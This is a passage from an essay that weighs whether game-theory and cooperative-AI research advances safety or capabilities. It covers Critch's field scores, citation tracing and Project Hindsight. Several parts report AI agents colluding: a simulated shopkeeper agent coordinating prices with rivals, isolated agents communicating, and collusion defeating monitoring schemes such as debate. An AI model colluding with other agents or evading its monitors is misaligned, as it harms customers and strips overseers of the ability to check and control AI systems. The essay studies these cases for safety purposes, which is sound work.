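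Comparing the gap between capability and safety before and after the research also differs from comparing the gap with and without the research. Without it, capability might still have reached 13 while safety reached only 5. The gap would then have been 8 instead of 7, so the research would have helped even though the gap grew while people were doing it.

### Whether safety research needs more capable models

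Some people argue that capability research is good for safety because researchers cannot study certain dangers or test certain protections until models are good enough. Christiano's experience with GPT-3 supports this, since most of the follow-up safety work on it went poorly. So does a 2022 Anthropic paper quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay in favour of safety methods that also make AI more useful. Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless reduced the abilities of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but improved the abilities of larger ones. Researchers who worked only with small models would have wrongly concluded that this training generally makes models less able.

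Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems are neglected while many people are already improving capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for others to build better models and then use them. This is a good reply to a safety researcher who wants to spend a year improving a model's reasoning, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that capability progress helps safety overall, since somebody still has to build the better models.

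How much is lost by waiting also depends on the subject. Someone proving a theorem about voting rules needs no new model, but someone testing whether a supervisor can catch a very skilled AI agent cheating needs an agent that is good at cheating. For game theory at AI companies, the argument therefore supports experiments with advanced agents more than it supports the mathematics.

People can also argue that more capable models will do the safety research themselves. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capability research gives clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. Its author considers the forecast very uncertain. Improving only the abilities that safety research needs would be difficult, because capability research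 needs many of the same ones. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives the example of reasoning about questions without checkable answers. AI is bad at this, and getting better at it would speed up both kinds of research.

If the forecast is right, waiting for better models to do safety research would mean that capabilities at first advance much faster than safety. To prepare, its author recommends building tools and benchmarks for automated safety research now, and giving safety researchers access to models that other people do not have.

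### Whether to avoid safety work that makes AI more useful

*The case for a negative alignment tax* challenges the idea that researchers should avoid safety work that might also advance capabilities. An alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI system safe. The tax is negative if a safety technique makes the system more useful, and then even developers who don't care about safety will adopt the technique to keep up with competitors. The essay's main example is RLHF. It also reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities.

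The delay formula shows when this argument works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research makes two safety techniques each arrive 12 months sooner. The first reaches 30% of developers and brings capabilities forward by half a month, while the second reaches 90% and brings them forward by a month. If k is the harm from each month of faster capabilities, the net contributions are 3.6 − 0.5k and 10.8 − k, so the second technique is better if k is below 14.4. Somebody who thinks k is higher than that should prefer the first, even though fewer developers will use it.

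One good objection from commenters on the essay was that a technique's safety can often be separated from its usefulness. If raters in RLHF judged only whether answers were helpful, and not whether they were harmless, the model would probably be at least as capable. Training it to refuse dangerous requests would still be a burden on developers, even though RLHF as a whole benefits them. An assessor can test for this by training one model with the full technique and another without the safety part. If the second model is just as useful but much less safe, a developer could keep the benefits and leave out the protection.

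The other objection was that safety research might make AI more useful on average while dangerous AI remained easier to build than safe AI. The essay accepted this, but said a technique good enough to steer developers towards safe designs would still be worth having.

They were especially hopeful about AI that understands other people's minds and takes their interests into account. Game-theory researchers at AI companies have worked on similar skills, and the first objection applies to those skills too. A developer could keep an agent's ability to predict what people want and remove its concern for whether they get it. Research that improves only this ability to predict should therefore count mainly as capabilities research, even if the researchers call it work on cooperation.

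### When only careful developers use a technique

A safety technique that takes time or money may slow down the developers who use it and leave more reckless ones in the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful and a reckless developer are equally likely to build the most powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful one wins and 20% if the reckless one does, or 15% overall. A new technique halves the careful developer's risk to 5%, but also makes that developer less likely to win. If the careful developer's chance of winning falls to p, the overall risk in percent is 5p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 15p. The technique lowers the overall risk only if p stays above one third.

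*Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a similar problem between rival countries. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, the lagging country uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This suggests that a careful leader with a comfortable advantage can safely slow down, but that this is dangerous if it lets a reckless rival catch up.

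The usual reply is to get everyone to adopt the technique, by law or by making it cheap. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that research can lower the cost of a safety feature, which makes future developers more likely to include it. But a rule can fail if people resent it. The United States required locks on nuclear weapons, but Sandberg notes that the armed forces were slow to install them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

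Some developers conclude that because they are careful, they should race to stay ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and think the resources spent on racing might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

Benchmarks cannot show any of this, because they only compare a model that uses the technique with one that doesn't. The assessor also has to estimate who would adopt the technique and how much it would slow them down. In the example, halving the careful developer's risk would look excellent on any benchmark, even if it raised the overall risk.

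### Theorems and groups of agents

Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection and other areas of safety research that had no well-established benchmarks. Much game-theory research also lacks such benchmarks, so an assessor testing it has to make choices that could determine the result.

A theorem's effect on safety depends on the system that uses it. Brown and Sandholm, for example, proved that one kind of search does not make a poker strategy easier to exploit. In a poker program, the theorem improves play and does nothing for safety. If someone used the same guarantee to limit how badly an untrusted AI model could exploit its supervisor, the gain would be mostly in safety. To test the theorem's effect, an assessor would have to choose a system that uses it, a version of that system that does not, and a measure of safety. An impossibility theorem is even harder to test, because its main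 benefit may be that nobody builds a system that was bound to fail.

When many agents interact, the assessor has to decide whose safety to measure. Agents that fix prices, for example, benefit sellers at their customers' expense. The correlation between capability and safety also depends on the game. Larger networks made DeepMind's agents more aggressive when gathering apples but more cooperative when hunting, so the correlation would be negative in the gathering game and positive in the hunting game.

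Testing groups also takes much more work than testing single models. The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested could form 351 pairs and 3,276 groups of three, counting groups that include the same model more than once. Each group would need a capability score as well as a safety score. The capability score could be the average of the members' scores, the score of the weakest member, or a measure of what the group can do together. OpenAI's newer multi-agent research is meant to improve what groups can do together, so an assessor who averaged the members' scores could miss the capability gain completely.

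## Scoring research on cooperation, voting rules and multi-agent learning

Where game-theory research has no benchmark, someone has to judge how people will probably use it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch did this for ten fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Critch scored each field out of 10 for how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The scores account for harmful uses as well as helpful ones, so they roughly measure net contribution. Critch called them "entirely subjective".

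Critch also scored each field on how much a safety-minded researcher would learn from it and how neglected it was. A field counted as neglected if its technical progress fell short of what was needed, however much people were talking about it. The table shows the three of the ten fields that include game theory, along with two others for comparison.

| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
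|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decisions and games) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Preference learning, which includes RLHF | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Critch counts mechanism design and algorithmic game theory, the computational study of strategic behaviour, as parts of computational social choice. So game theory scores 2, 3 or 7, depending on which part someone means.

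### Why Critch scored the fields so differently

Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored 2 because Critch expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. The most helpful projects would teach separately trained agents to cooperate even when they compete, since conflicts between fleets could badly harm bystanders. But Critch warned that agents that cooperate well might also cooperate "at the exclusion of humans", who could gradually lose influence to machines that work together better and faster.

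Part of the worry is that small risks add up over many operations. Suppose AI systems carry out a million operations, each with a small, independent chance of disaster. For even a 55% chance that all of them are safe, each one must be 99.99994% safe, because 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55.

Critch's argument for computational social choice starts from his expectation that companies would learn to build powerful AI that does what its user wants, and would sell it widely. The economy would then become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so they would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Somebody would have to decide what those algorithms should enforce on behalf of millions of people who disagree, and computational social choice is the most mature field that studies such decisions.

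Critch thought research could also make regulation more likely. A company can resist a proposed rule by saying that nobody knows how to comply with it, and that excuse is more convincing when a solution is ten years away than when it is one year away. Critch also thought it would be a terrible idea to leave the subject to future AI systems, because people who had not studied it could not check the systems' answers.

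The score of 7 therefore depends on governments asking for such rules and companies obeying them. A company could also use the same mathematics to divide computing power among its own agents, which would mainly improve its products.

### Objections from Christiano and Shah

Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, said he would have ranked the fields differently, though he had not yet thought about it deeply. He was struck by how far computational social choice ranked above the others, including multi-agent learning. He argued that if AI systems can faithfully serve one person, firms and governments can use the same techniques, and people's AI systems can represent them in existing markets and democracies. He agreed that laws and institutions might not keep up, but he would rather improve them directly or make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He did not think computer scientists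 were the best people to do either.

Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society safer. The assistants also have to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair, or people will fight over what the assistants are doing.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about when companies release products. Critch assumed that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability leads to an earlier release without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. The following example uses invented numbers. Reliability and speed both start at 3 and rise by one point a year, and a research result immediately adds 2 points to reliability.

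| Release rule | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | Released after 2 years, reliability 5 | Released now, reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 | Released after 2 years, reliability 5 | Released after 1 year, reliability 6 |

Under the first rule, the research only speeds up deployment, while under the second it also makes the product safer. That discussion was about how well AI copes with unfamiliar conditions, but the same question arises for cooperation. If companies will not release teams of agents until the agents work together smoothly, research on cooperation brings those releases forward.

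Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, defended preference learning, one of the two fields to which Critch gave his lowest score, 1 out of 10. Shah expected most regulation to require something vague, such as fairness. Developers would have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the AI to behave that way, and make sure it still behaves that way in new situations. The last two steps need the two fields that Critch scored lowest. Shah thought the deeper disagreement was about which risks were largest, and he was much more optimistic than Critch that governance would turn out well by default.

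Shah's argument shows that a voting rule is of little use if nobody can make an AI system follow it, but not that preference learning needs more researchers. Critch scored preference learning low partly because advertisers and technology companies already had strong reasons to fund it.

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, questioned whether a lack of research holds regulation back. Companies that make medical equipment must already document how they develop it and let a regulator inspect the records, and governments could require the same of AI companies without new techniques. Holtman's objection was about interpretability, fairness and accountability, but it also weakens the case for computational social choice.

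Sammy Martin, who was studying how learning agents behave under different voting rules, asked whether that work belonged to multi-agent learning or to social choice. The DeepMind project in which an agent learned to divide investment returns by competing for votes is also hard to classify. It could get a 2 for its training method or a 7 for its subject, so an assessor should score what a project makes possible and ignore the name of its field.

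### The 2030 forecasts, as they look in 2026

Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to keep growing because it gives learning algorithms a good series of challenges, and forecast that its neglect would fall from 4 to 0 by 2030. Interest has grown as predicted, and OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that although research has shown how to train AI systems to cooperate more reliably, developers do not yet train agents based on language models to deal with competing or hostile agents. Developers have therefore not applied the existing techniques to the agents people use, even as the need for them has grown. By Critch's definition of neglect, a score of 0 by 2030 looks too optimistic.

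Critch expected the neglect score for computational social choice to fall from 5 to 4. This forecast is almost impossible to check, because a one-point change on a subjective scale is consistent with nearly any amount of progress.

### The case for cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues made a more hopeful case a month after Critch's essay. They distinguished the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its owner wants from the "horizontal" problem of getting several owners and their machines to work together. They proposed a field devoted to the horizontal problem and named it "Cooperative AI" because labels such as "game theory" do not make the purpose of the research clear.

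Dafoe and colleagues' examples range from drivers merging in traffic to countries preparing for a pandemic. Countries would all gain from sharing data and pooling supplies, but each may hide an outbreak or break its promises in a crisis. They acknowledged that the understanding, communication and commitment that help in such situations can also do harm.

| Skill | Protective use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
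| Understanding | A self-driving car realises that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not seen it | An agent works out an opponent's weaknesses in order to exploit them |
| Communication | A government reports an outbreak in a way that other governments can believe | An agent learns which lies other people will take for the truth |
| Commitment | Two rivals bind themselves to keep an agreement | An extortionist makes a threat that the victim has to believe |

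Commitment can lead both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate. Suppose one suspect can bind himself to stay silent if, and only if, the other does. The other then gets one year in prison for staying silent and two for testifying, so both stay silent. An unconditional promise of silence would not work, because the other suspect could testify and go free.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. With Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs, each driver gets 1 point if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, since 0.5 is better than 0. This prevents a crash but leaves the other driver with half a point less than if both had swerved. If both drivers lock their wheels, they crash.

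Cooperation can also hurt the people it excludes, as when sellers fix prices or criminals learn to trust one another. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them, which would make it hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to compete.

They nevertheless suggested that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm, and gave three reasons. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone gets them, just as two chess players who both train harder stay evenly matched. And in biology and history, larger cooperating groups seem to have done better than smaller ones that lived off others.

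Critch's warning challenges the second reason most. If AI agents become better at bargaining and making threats while people do not, the improvements do not cancel out. The hypothesis covers only widely shared improvements, so even if it is true, it gives no reassurance about research that improves machines alone.

Dafoe and colleagues therefore asked which abilities help cooperation more than coercion. This amounts to applying differential technological development, the idea of developing protections first, to individual skills. They suggested that contracts may be safer than one-sided commitments because everyone bound by a contract must agree to it. A channel for messages that require no sacrifice from the sender may also be fairly safe, because the listener can ignore them.

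An assessor could test a training method by having the same agents play two games, one in which they negotiate deals that benefit everyone and another in which they sell to a customer who is better off when they compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that methods A and B both raise the share of good deals reached in the first game from 40% to 70%. In the second game, A raises overcharging from 10% to 12%, while B raises it to 40%. A is clearly the better safety research, but an assessor who used only the first game would have rated them equal. Even with both games, the assessor would still have to guess how often real situations resemble each one.

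### Evidence from agents that interact

Collusion of this kind has since appeared in tests. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, playing a shopkeeper in a simulated business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Simpler pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages.

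Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Errors that are harmless in one agent can build up as they pass through a network, and a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. They also note that more and more AI safety proposals, such as debate, rely on several AI systems. These protections fail if the systems collude instead of checking one another. Research on collusion therefore contributes to safety even if the only goal is to control a single powerful model.

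Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They propose keeping such groups safe by having the agents trade in controlled markets, an idea that extends earlier work on virtual economies. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and trading would slow automatically when something looked wrong. Agents would also pay for harm they do to others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text.

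One of their proposals is for an agent to put down a deposit before a high-stakes task and lose it if an overseer finds misconduct. Researchers can use game theory to calculate how large the deposit should be. If cheating gains the agent 10 units (again an invented number) and the overseer catches cheating 20% of the time, the deposit must exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 units to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the overseer catches it only 5% of the time, the deposit must exceed 200 units. The calculation holds only if the agent cares about losing the deposit.

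Tomašev and colleagues also see that safety checks could put careful agents out of business by making them slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but admit that costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance. These are problems in mechanism design, so the proposal supports Critch's view that people will need the field. It does not show that the field can solve them, since most of the tools come from economics and financial regulation, and somebody still has to build and test the markets. Their claim that people develop multi-agent systems mainly to improve performance also supports Critch's low score for multi-agent learning.

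### Whether earlier game theory helped after the July attack

In an investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. This was an obvious time to use any practical protection that research on cooperation at AI companies had produced.

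There is no evidence that anyone did. OpenAI said it would tighten its safeguards, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a "losing battle" to rely only on more secure test environments. She wanted a new science of why models cheat and minimum standards enforced on every company. A game theorist would recognise the request for standards, because a company may not want to be cautious unless its rivals are too, but Cotra did not need any laboratory's research to make it.

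In October, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) used the attack as a worked example. Mean field games are a branch of game theory in which each player responds to the overall behaviour of a very large crowd. The paper applied game theory to the attack after it happened, which is different from earlier research helping to contain it.

The lack of evidence makes it somewhat less likely that the laboratories' game theory contributed a lot to safety. It does not prove that the contribution was zero, because companies keep many details of their security private and engineers often use ideas without saying where they came from.

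### How two careful judges can reach opposite verdicts

In an example with invented numbers, a paper shows how to train agents from different companies to keep their agreements with one another. Two judges accept that the work would cut the risk of disastrous conflict between AI systems by a quarter and raise the risk of AI systems jointly excluding people by half. They disagree only about how large those risks were to begin with.

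| | Risk of conflict | Risk of exclusion | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 8% before, 6% after | 2% before, 3% after | Down 1 percentage point |
| Second judge | 2% before, 1.5% after | 8% before, 12% after | Up 3.5 percentage points |

The judges already agree about what the paper does, so to settle this they would need evidence about the world its agents will enter, such as whether people will keep control of the institutions the agents work in. More experiments on the agents would not settle it. Christiano expected AI systems to work largely through existing firms, markets and governments. Critch expected those institutions to become too slow, and thought the most likely causes of extinction were things other than individual systems failing to do what their users want.

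Two judges who agree about both risks could still disagree about the paper if one expects the technique to spread between rival companies and the other expects it to stay among one company's agents. A company running thousands of agents has a reason to develop the technique itself, because agents that keep agreements are more useful to it. If it would have done so within a few months, the paper changes little inside that company. The paper's main effect may then be on agreements between rivals, which no single company has as much reason to work on. The judge who expects the technique to spread between rivals will therefore see more safety in the paper.

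## Tracing the papers that cite a result

Citation tracing means finding the later papers that cite a result and recording how each one uses it. Researchers usually cite the work they build on, so these papers are a partial record of who used the result and for what. Two judges who disagree about how people will use a result can wait a few years and then check that record.

Somebody has to read the papers that cite a result, because a citation count can include papers that only mention it. A well-known result can have thousands of citing papers, so that person will have to read a sample.

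### The procedure

1. Choose the seed papers, the ones whose influence is in question, from the list of work that makes up the research line.
2. Collect every paper that cites them from an open index such as OpenAlex, so that other people can repeat the search.
3. Draw a random sample of the citing papers.
4. Have two people read each sampled paper separately and record why it cites the seed and what the paper is for.
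5. Check how often the two people agree, then settle their disagreements.
6. Take the papers that used the result and trace who used those papers in turn.

An index may list a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article of the same result as three works, so the assessor should merge them first. The assessor should also settle the definitions before anyone starts reading. In the examples here, the seed paper describes a way to train agents to keep their agreements.

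| Purpose of the citation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Mentions the result | An introduction lists it with nine other papers on cooperation |
| Comparison | Measures something else against it | A new training method beats it in a bargaining game |
| Use | Applies it unchanged | A company trains its purchasing agents with it |
| Extension | Changes or generalises it | Somebody adapts it to agreements among 50 agents |

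Only citations that use or extend the result show that anyone built on it. When a citation is hard to classify, the coders can ask whether the citing researchers would have had to work differently if the seed paper had not existed.

The coders also mark each citing paper as safety, capability or neither. A safety paper measures or reduces some harm from AI, a capability paper makes AI systems better at their tasks, and a paper on auctions for fishing rights does neither. If a paper does both, the coders classify it by its main result and note the other.

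Two coders can often agree by luck when one answer is much more common. Suppose each of them marks 44 of 200 papers as building on the result. If each had picked those 44 at random, they would agree on about 66% of the papers, because 0.22² + 0.78² = 0.66. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the coders actually agree on 90% of the papers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. If kappa is much lower than that, the definitions are probably too vague, and the coders should rewrite them and try again on new papers.

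The last step matters because a theorem may reach a product only through somebody else's software. But a later paper may use a part of the software that has nothing to do with the theorem, so the coders have to check which part it used. They can usually trace only one extra generation, because if every paper has 50 citing papers, the second generation has 2,500 and the third has 125,000.

### An example with 200 papers

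Suppose 3,000 papers cite the seed and the coders read 200 of them. They find 14 that build on the result for safety and 30 for capabilities. The other 156 only mention it, compare something with it, or use it for something else.

The safety share is 14 ÷ 200 = 7%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n papers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), or 3.5 percentage points here. The capability share is 15%, plus or minus 4.9 points. The full set of 3,000 papers therefore probably contains 105 to 315 safety uses and 300 to 600 capability uses.

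The difference between the two shares is 8 points, with a margin of about 6.4. Because the difference is larger than its margin, the assessor can say with reasonable confidence that more published papers built on the result for capabilities than for safety, even though the ranges for the two shares overlap slightly.

Finding 30 capability uses and 14 safety uses doesn't show that the result did more for capabilities than for safety, because some uses matter more than others. The result did good overall if the average safety use did more than about 2.1 times as much good as the average capability use did harm, but the sample contains no information about that ratio. It also can't show what the 44 groups of researchers would have done without the result, and some of them could probably have used another method.

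The share of research in the field that concerns safety matters too. In Strauss and colleagues' count, about 12% of papers on generative AI concerned safety or reliability. In the example, 14 of the 44 uses (32%) are for safety. If those figures are comparable, safety researchers used the result much more often for their numbers than capability researchers did. Critics could still accurately cite the 30 capability uses, just as supporters could cite the 32%.

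### What a citation usually means

A citation is weak evidence that the cited paper influenced the citing one. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 researchers in 15 fields about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents said 54% of the references had influenced them little or not at all. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to have had a substantial influence, so a famous paper may matter even more than its citation count suggests. Respondents may have misremembered what influenced them or preferred to name a famous paper, but they know things about their own work that no reader can learn from the text.

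For *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019), Cohan, Ammar and colleagues paid online workers to sort 11,020 citations by reading the sentences around them. The citations came mainly from computer science and medicine. The workers marked 58% as background, 29% as using a method and 13% as comparing results. Counting every citation as a use would have overstated the number of uses more than threefold.

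Tracing has already worked on a large part of AI research. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and her colleagues studied 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at a leading computer-vision conference, and the patents that cited them. In a random sample, Nature (2025) reported, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved images of people or the spaces they live in, and only 1% of each involved purely non-human data. Including patents is useful because they can reveal commercial interest that later papers do not. But Kalluri's team classified what the work was about, which is easier than deciding whether a patent's inventors needed the paper they cited.

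### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US government paid for two much larger tracing projects in the 1960s. Both worked backwards from finished technology to the research behind it, and they reached opposite conclusions about basic science.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes a study of what the Department of Defense had gained from its research budget. Teams of government scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a cargo plane. They looked for technology that earlier systems had lacked and traced it back to "events", each a new idea together with the work of examining or testing it. The teams had about three months for each system and found 710 events, which the project's director thought was between a third and a half of what a fuller search would have found.

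Weapon builders had mostly used research done with a purpose in mind. For 61% of the events, the objective was to meet a specific system requirement. Only a few came from basic science. A draft of the first published findings called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, raised concerns about that section, and the department changed it to say that science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

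The NSF then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which traced five inventions. About 70% of the events in the study were "nonmission" research, meaning the researchers wanted knowledge and had no particular application in mind.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense, which wanted useful weapons for its money | NSF, which wanted to show the value of basic research |
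| What it traced | 20 weapon systems, mostly improvements on older ones | Magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation |
| How far back it went | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Where it stopped | The finished weapon | The invention's first introduction |
| How it defined events | A new idea and the work of testing it | Key pieces of research and development, sorted by the researchers' motives |
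| Basic science | A handful of 710 events | About 70% of events |

#### How much the time window explains

Critics of Hindsight mostly blamed its 1945 starting date. The TRACES researchers began their history of magnetic ferrites, a material for computer memory, with crystal chemistry in 1895, found the most activity in the 1930s and ended with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Starting in 1945 would have excluded most of that history. The Hindsight teams also found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, long enough that it was likely to fall outside the study's window.

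But the window is only part of the explanation. TRACES reports that 70% of nonmission events and 38% of mission-oriented events had happened by 20 years before the invention. Suppose it had found 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, and had ignored everything more than 20 years old. It would have kept 21 nonmission events. It would also have kept about 19 of the other 30 if they were all mission-oriented research, or possibly all 30 if they were all late development work. Nonmission research would still have made up between 41% and 53% of the total, far more than a handful out of 710.

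Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what the two projects traced. A new missile that improves on an old one needs a lot of engineering and not much new science, while the first electron microscope needed both. The definitions may also have mattered, because TRACES sorted research by motive, and a separate team judged the motives for each invention without detailed common rules. A chemist working on a new magnetic material in the 1930s could easily have been both curious about crystals and hoping to improve telephones.

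Each sponsor's study reached a conclusion that suited the sponsor. The Department of Defense estimated that it had spent $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, while industry and other agencies had spent $6 billion in the same areas. It found that 95% of the knowledge in its weapons came from work it had supported directly or indirectly, and concluded that it could not rely on others to do the research. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) takes the department's side and accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. The NSF's five inventions are a small sample, and there is no sign that they were picked at random. But Hindsight ignored everything before 1945, so it isn't a fair test of basic science either.

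#### Counting the transistor once

Critics also objected that Hindsight gave every event the same weight. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, attacked the project's framework, and critics pointed out that one of its few events from basic science was the transistor. The transistor changed what nearly every later weapon could do, but it counted no more than a better torpedo part.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 99 of 100 events come from engineering and are worth 1 unit each, while the other comes from science and is worth 500 units. Science then accounts for 1% of the events and 83% of the value.

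The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering knew that events differed in importance. It listed transistor technology among four groups of scientific work on which many systems relied, and thought that nobody could have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids. It also warned readers not to treat its findings as a judgement on fundamental research. The project was meant to calculate the value of research relative to its cost, but the Office never found a satisfactory way to do so. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon, and each weapon improved because many advances worked together. The Shapley value is a way to divide such joint credit, but nobody could have calculated it for a single system with hundreds of contributors.

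Citation tracing has the same weakness because each sampled paper counts once, and sampling makes it worse. If one of the 3,000 papers in the earlier example turned the result into a training method that every laboratory adopted, a random sample of 200 would miss that paper 93% of the time. The assessor should therefore also read the 20 or so most-cited papers in the full set and report them separately so that they do not distort the percentages.

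### When the citation records are wrong

A dispute about whether science is slowing down shows how much can depend on the quality of an index. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper on its own or together with the older work it cites:

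CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means the paper completely displaced earlier work, and −1 means it only consolidated that work. Park and colleagues reported that average scores had fallen by around 90% since 1945. Newspapers covered the finding widely, and it came up in Congressional hearings.

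Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that most of the decline came from faulty records. Suppose that six later papers cite only a given paper, two cite both it and its references, and 12 cite only its references. The paper's score is (6 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.2. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, the 12 papers drop out and the other eight all seem to cite the paper alone, so the score becomes 8 ÷ 8 = 1, the highest possible score. If old records have more missing lists than new ones, science will seem to become less disruptive as record-keeping improves.

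Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in plotting software had left them out of two of the original charts, but the main analysis included them. When they checked 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some. Without the suspect records, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

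Park, Leahey and Funk, who reported the original finding, accept in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the charts were wrong but say that the finding survives. When they applied their critics' statistical model to the original data, the average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper scores 0.131. They also found that about 20% of the critics' main dataset was not research. It included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which really do have no references.

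*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, three years after the critics first submitted it. The original authors reject the critique, so it is better described as a criticism than as a scientific correction, which is what VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, calls it. The critique's title also became milder, changing from "the hidden drivers" of the decline in 2024 to "can partially drive" it in *Nature*, both referring to the faulty records.

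Macher, Rutzer and Weder argued in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) that the original study had ignored citations to patents from before 1976. When they counted those citations, the average score for 1980 fell from 0.39 to 0.09, leaving little room for a later decline. According to The Economist, Alexander Michael Petersen and colleagues objected that average scores should fall anyway as the number of papers available to cite grows.

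Outsiders have struggled to settle the argument because the original study relied partly on Web of Science, a commercial database whose records the authors could not share. The critics used a free alternative, and each side blames the other's data. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, take no side but argue that people who study science should use open data so that others can check their work. An open index can also contain mistakes, as the children's books show, but other people can find them.

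An assessor tracing an AI result can quickly test whether a citation index covers safety and capabilities papers equally well. They can collect 30 papers that they already know build on the result, 15 on safety and 15 on capabilities, and count how many the index lists as citing it. If the index lists 14 of the capabilities papers but only 8 of the safety papers, relying on it will make the result look less useful for safety than it was. This could easily happen, because safety researchers publish a lot on blogs and forums that a citation index may not cover.

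### Problems particular to AI research

#### Companies that do not publish

The most important uses of a result may never appear in a paper, and capability uses are the most likely to stay secret. Strauss and colleagues' evidence of a decline in company publishing ends in March 2025, so it cannot show how much further the decline has gone. In September 2025, Nature (2025) was still urging AI companies to put their models through peer review, and cited Google's medical model Med-PaLM as evidence that a company can do this with its own model. This suggests that most companies were not yet doing so.

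An assessor can calculate how much unpublished uses might change the ratio of capability to safety uses. The earlier example had 14 safety uses and 30 capability uses, a ratio of 2.1. If researchers published 80% of their safety uses but only 20% of their capability uses, the true numbers would be 17.5 and 150, and the ratio would be 8.6. If they published half of each, the ratio would still be 2.1. So the assessor needs to estimate how the two publication rates differ more than how secretive the companies are overall. Former employees may be able to help with that estimate.

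#### Ideas that people no longer cite

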